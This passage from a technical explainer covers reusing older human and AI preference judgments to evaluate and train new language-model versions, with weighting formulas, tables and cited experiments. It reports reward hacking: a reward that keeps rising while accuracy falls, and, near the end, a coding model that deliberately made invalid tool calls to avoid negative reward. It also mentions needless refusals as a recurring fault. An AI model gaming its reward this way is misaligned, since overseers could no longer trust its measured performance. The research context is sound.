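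Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. If three models each score a response 0.8, its true score may be 0.8, or it may be 0.4 and all three may overrate it equally. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a general proof that scores alone can't distinguish such cases. Reward models trained on the same old pairs are likely to share errors. If they all learned from version 1's data that longer is better, they will agree in overrating version 3's overlong answers. In one of the paper's tests, averaging four reward models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

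Disagreement may be least useful for detecting errors on unfamiliar responses, where the company needs it most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 near the training data and 0.03 away from it, though it studied a different task, predicting the effects of actions. High disagreement is still a good reason to collect labels, but the scores can be wrong even when disagreement is low.

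#### A classifier for old and new responses

The company can train a classifier to tell version 1's responses from version 3's. If the classifier does no better than guessing on responses it has not seen, the company has found no difference between the two sets. If it does better, the responses differ, but the difference may be harmless, such as a new closing phrase. In the A, B, C example, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time, whether the reward model gives C the correct 0.9 or the incorrect 0.5.

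There seems to be no good evidence on how well such a classifier predicts a reward model's errors. In the closest result, from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a classifier detected altered inputs that had reversed a reward model's preference. It worked much better with features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into simpler parts, than with the raw activity. But the researchers trained it on known reversals, which they had produced by rewording responses or adding misleading phrases. The company doesn't yet know which of version 3's responses its reward model gets wrong.

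#### Implausibly high win rates

A predicted win rate far above those of earlier releases is the easiest warning to check, and it would have caught Meta's version 12. That is only one case, so the rate of false warnings is unknown. A steady rise in the score doesn't show that the model is improving. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four language models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

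#### Choosing what to label

These signals can also help decide which responses people should judge. If the company samples some responses more often than others, it must divide each residual by that response's chance of selection, or the correction will be biased. Every response, including those that look safe, also needs some chance of selection. The most efficient plan samples responses in proportion to how unpredictable their labels are. But in a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, sampling every response with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% higher than that of the best possible plan.

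## Combining feedback from several model versions

By the time version 3 is ready, the company may also have judgments of version 2. Suppose it has 5,000 judgments of each earlier version. Version 2 is more similar to version 3, so judgments of it are more informative, but those of version 1 are still useful.

### One weight for the whole pool

The obvious approach is to weight each judgment by the version that wrote the response. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, show that this wastes data. A better weight divides the new policy's probability by the average of the old policies' probabilities:

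w_mix(x, y) = π(y | x) / π_avg(y | x), where π_avg = Σ (nₖ/n) πₖ, summed over the old versions k

Here nₖ is the number of judgments of version k and n is the total. The formula treats the pooled responses as if they came from a single policy that picks an old version at random and answers as that version. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before, and only the pool as a whole has to cover version 3. A response that version 1 could never have written is still covered if version 2 could have written it.

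The table adds a version 2 to the example with responses A, B and C.

| Response | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average | Version 3 | Separate weights (v1, v2) | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.2, 0.86 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 10, 2 | 3.3 |

With separate weights, a judgment of C counts 10 times if version 1 wrote the response and twice if version 2 did, although the response is the same. With mixture weights, it counts 3.3 times in both cases. The next table gives the resulting standard errors for the 10,000 judgments.

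| Method | Plain weights | Self-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, both batches counted equally | 0.0155 | 0.0069 |
| Version 2's batch alone | 0.0109 | 0.0067 |
| Mixture weights | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
| Separate weights, batches combined by precision | 0.0102 | 0.0059 |

Weighting both batches equally is worse than discarding version 1's judgments. Self-normalized mixture weights work best, and make the pooled judgments as informative as about 6,800 fresh ones.

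Plain mixture weights can give a higher variance than dropping a batch. In an example by Agarwal and colleagues with one judgment from each of two old policies, the variance was 64.27 with separate weights and 12.43 with mixture weights, but 4.27 without the more distant policy's judgment. Weighting the two policies' estimates by precision gave 4.19. Self-normalization removes this problem in large samples. Because n · π_avg is at least nₖ · πₖ for every response, a self-normalized mixture estimate is then never less precise than an estimate from any single batch. With many judgments, still split equally between the two policies, its variance in that example is about an eleventh of the closer batch's.

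Combining by precision also has a weakness, because the company has to estimate each batch's variance from the data. If version 1's batch happens to contain no C, its weights look even and its estimated variance is small, so this less informative batch gets too much influence.

Two later papers improve on both methods. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, derive the estimator with the lowest variance, which combines mixture weights with a reward model in the doubly robust form. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, get part of the benefit without a reward model. They add a correction to each record:

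Σ αₖ [1 − πₖ(y | x) / π_avg(y | x)], summed over the old versions

This correction averages zero over the pool, so it adds no bias. When a sample happens to contain too many responses typical of one version, the correction offsets some of the resulting error. Finding the best α values means solving one linear equation per old version. On four classification datasets recast as decision problems, the method had a lower error than each simpler weighting in all 276 comparisons. The datasets had between 6 and 26 possible answers, so these results are weak evidence about long text. No pooling method helps much if version 3 is 20 nats away from every earlier version.

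### When some probabilities are lost

Mixture weights require the probability of every stored response under every old version. Probabilities recorded during generation cover only the version that generated the response. The company has to compute the others by running version 2's responses through version 1 and version 1's through version 2, which is subject to all the sources of error described earlier.

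If the company has deleted version 1 but kept the recorded probabilities, it can still weight version 1's batch separately. If the probabilities are gone too, it should leave version 1's judgments out of the weighted estimate and use them to train the reward model for a doubly robust estimate. It must not keep the judgments in the weighted estimate while omitting version 1 from the average. In the example, dividing by version 2's probabilities alone gives an estimate of 0.53 instead of 0.71.

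The company could also estimate the missing probabilities. When Huh and Seo did this with logistic regression, their method still had the lower error in 262 of 276 comparisons, but it is no longer guaranteed to have the lowest variance. For free text, a classifier that distinguishes version 3's responses from the older versions' pooled responses estimates the mixture weight directly, although weights from a classifier did badly in the Chatbot Arena test described earlier.

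### Keeping all rounds or only the latest

For training, the main controlled evidence comes from the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. After labeling each round's new pairs with a large reward model, the team trained a small one, with 70 million parameters, on one of three datasets:

- the latest round only
- all rounds together, which made the dataset four times as large by the fourth round
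- a sample from all rounds, the same size as a single round

Training on all rounds gave the highest true reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. The ranking was already the same by the second round. The equal-sized sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having more data. But replacing some of the newest pairs with older ones in that sample did no harm.

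Combining the reward models from all rounds worked less well than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or parameters was no better overall than using the latest reward model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, though, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy did not recover from early overoptimization, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

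The same judge labeled every round in this experiment, so old labels were as valid as new ones. Meta's reward models, trained on every batch so far, also kept their accuracy on earlier batches. Nie and colleagues credit this to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible. But for each new model, they replaced their set of high-scoring example responses with one built from recent traffic.

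### Discounting by age

There seems to be no controlled test of discounting old preferences by age. A simple calculation shows what the discount should depend on. Suppose the company wants to know the average approval of some fixed set of responses. It has n_old judgments made under an earlier standard, which differs from today's by d on average, and a single judgment has a standard deviation of s. To minimise the expected squared error, each old judgment should count

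1 / (1 + n_old · d² / s²)

times as much as a new one. With 10,000 old judgments and s = 0.5, the factor is 0.2 if the standard has shifted by 1 percentage point and 0.01 if it has shifted by 5. However many old judgments there are, they are never worth more than s²/d² new ones, which is 100 for a shift of 5 points.

Age affects this only through d. At the rate measured in Chatbot Arena, the standard for approval would shift by 5 points in three months, but old preference pairs may need much less discounting. Halving the weight of each earlier round, for example, is a guess about d, which the company can measure by relabeling some old responses.

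### How often developers collect new feedback

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week with new human feedback. Meta updated its models less often. Its dated batches from late 2024 were 25 to 41 days apart, and it produced 15 versions of its social chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

Feedback from users' behavior can arrive much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' reactions. Cursor releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. In a comparison run on live users, edits were 2.28% more likely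 to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. For Tab, its model for suggesting code as the user types, Cursor reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

The cycles are short so that the model trains on responses from its current version, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy even then and requires large batches, and that older data would make overoptimization more likely. They also expect feedback to slow as the model takes on longer tasks. A company that pays people to compare answers can't collect feedback this quickly, and what users do is a different measure from what they prefer.

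Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared schedules directly at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts in one of three ways:

1. Collect all labels on the starting model's responses, then train once.
2. Collect 25,600 labels at a time, and after each round retrain from the start on all labels so far.
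3. Update the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

A fourth method updated just as often but also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as the first method did with 200,000. The team extrapolates that the saving would be a thousandfold at a million labels.

Updating often was not enough, as earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reward signal, which strengthens the push towards good responses and weakens the push away from bad ones. Both the labels and the evaluations came from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the experiment does not test whether people would be as consistent.

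### Where new labels do most good

Suppose the company can collect 500 new judgments. It could use them on a random sample of version 3's responses, on prompts that the old data covers poorly, or on pairs that its reward models rank differently.

#### Typical responses

Of the three, only a random sample can estimate version 3's quality without further correction. It also works well for training, as Razin's experiment showed. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a theoretical reason: successive policies should cover the best policy's responses much better than the original data does.

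In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing response pairs more carefully would work better than choosing them at random. They used DPO to train four models with up to 7 billion parameters on new responses labeled by AI judges. Some runs used random pairs, while others selected the prompts on which the model's output varied most and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Careful selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long.

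Selection did help in one case, when the team trained Gemma 2B to be harmless. Training on random pairs lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the score barely changed.

#### Disagreement

The selection rule that Oh and colleagues tested favors pairs that the model itself scores very differently, rather than pairs that several reward models disagree about. The evidence for using disagreement is more positive. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports high performance with far fewer comparisons using double Thompson sampling. This method draws two reward models at random from a range of plausible ones and requests a comparison of their highest-scored responses.

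The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report is consistent with this, but it combines the effects of selection, frequent updates and the added positive signal. Both methods also update their uncertainty estimates as labels arrive. A company that labels a single batch would have to rely on reward models trained on old pairs, and those models may all make the same errors on version 3's responses.

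#### Gaps in coverage

Random sampling is inefficient for problems the company already knows about. If Hindi conversations make up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 500 contains about 10 of them. For example, Meta's model often replied in English to users who wrote in Hindi, and its reward model favored English replies. Nie and colleagues collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and added examples of the failure to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team made both changes together, so the new pairs may account for only part of the improvement.

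Low reward scores don't reliably identify gaps. When Meta's team chose training prompts by their low average score, romantic and role-playing prompts were overrepresented fourfold, because longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. The team instead chose prompts where the scores of several responses to the same prompt varied most. It used this rule for reinforcement learning, and no one has tested it for choosing what people should label.

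The evidence favors using most of the labels on random responses, including the audit sample, and setting aside a quota for known gaps. If 100 of the 500 labels go to Hindi conversations, each of those should count 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 times in an overall average, and each of the others 0.98/0.80 ≈ 1.2 times. Pairs with high disagreement are worth adding if the company can retrain between batches.

### What old judgments still add

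Old pairs contain examples of faults that the new policy no longer shows. If a reward model is trained only on recent responses, its training data may contain no needless refusals, for instance, so it may not penalize them if they reappear. Razin's reward model lost accuracy in this way on other models' responses when it was trained only on the policy's own responses.

Faults can return after becoming less common. In Meta's project, the share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 17.9% in version 4, then rose to 22.2% in version 5 before falling again. Pairs collected when a fault was common can help the reward model recognize it later. Using these pairs to train a reward model is safer than training the language model directly on the stored responses, because direct training can keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model has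 already stopped giving.

Discarding failures can also teach a model to fail in ways that get discarded. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor at first discarded examples in which their model had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, since this avoided a negative reward. They fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.
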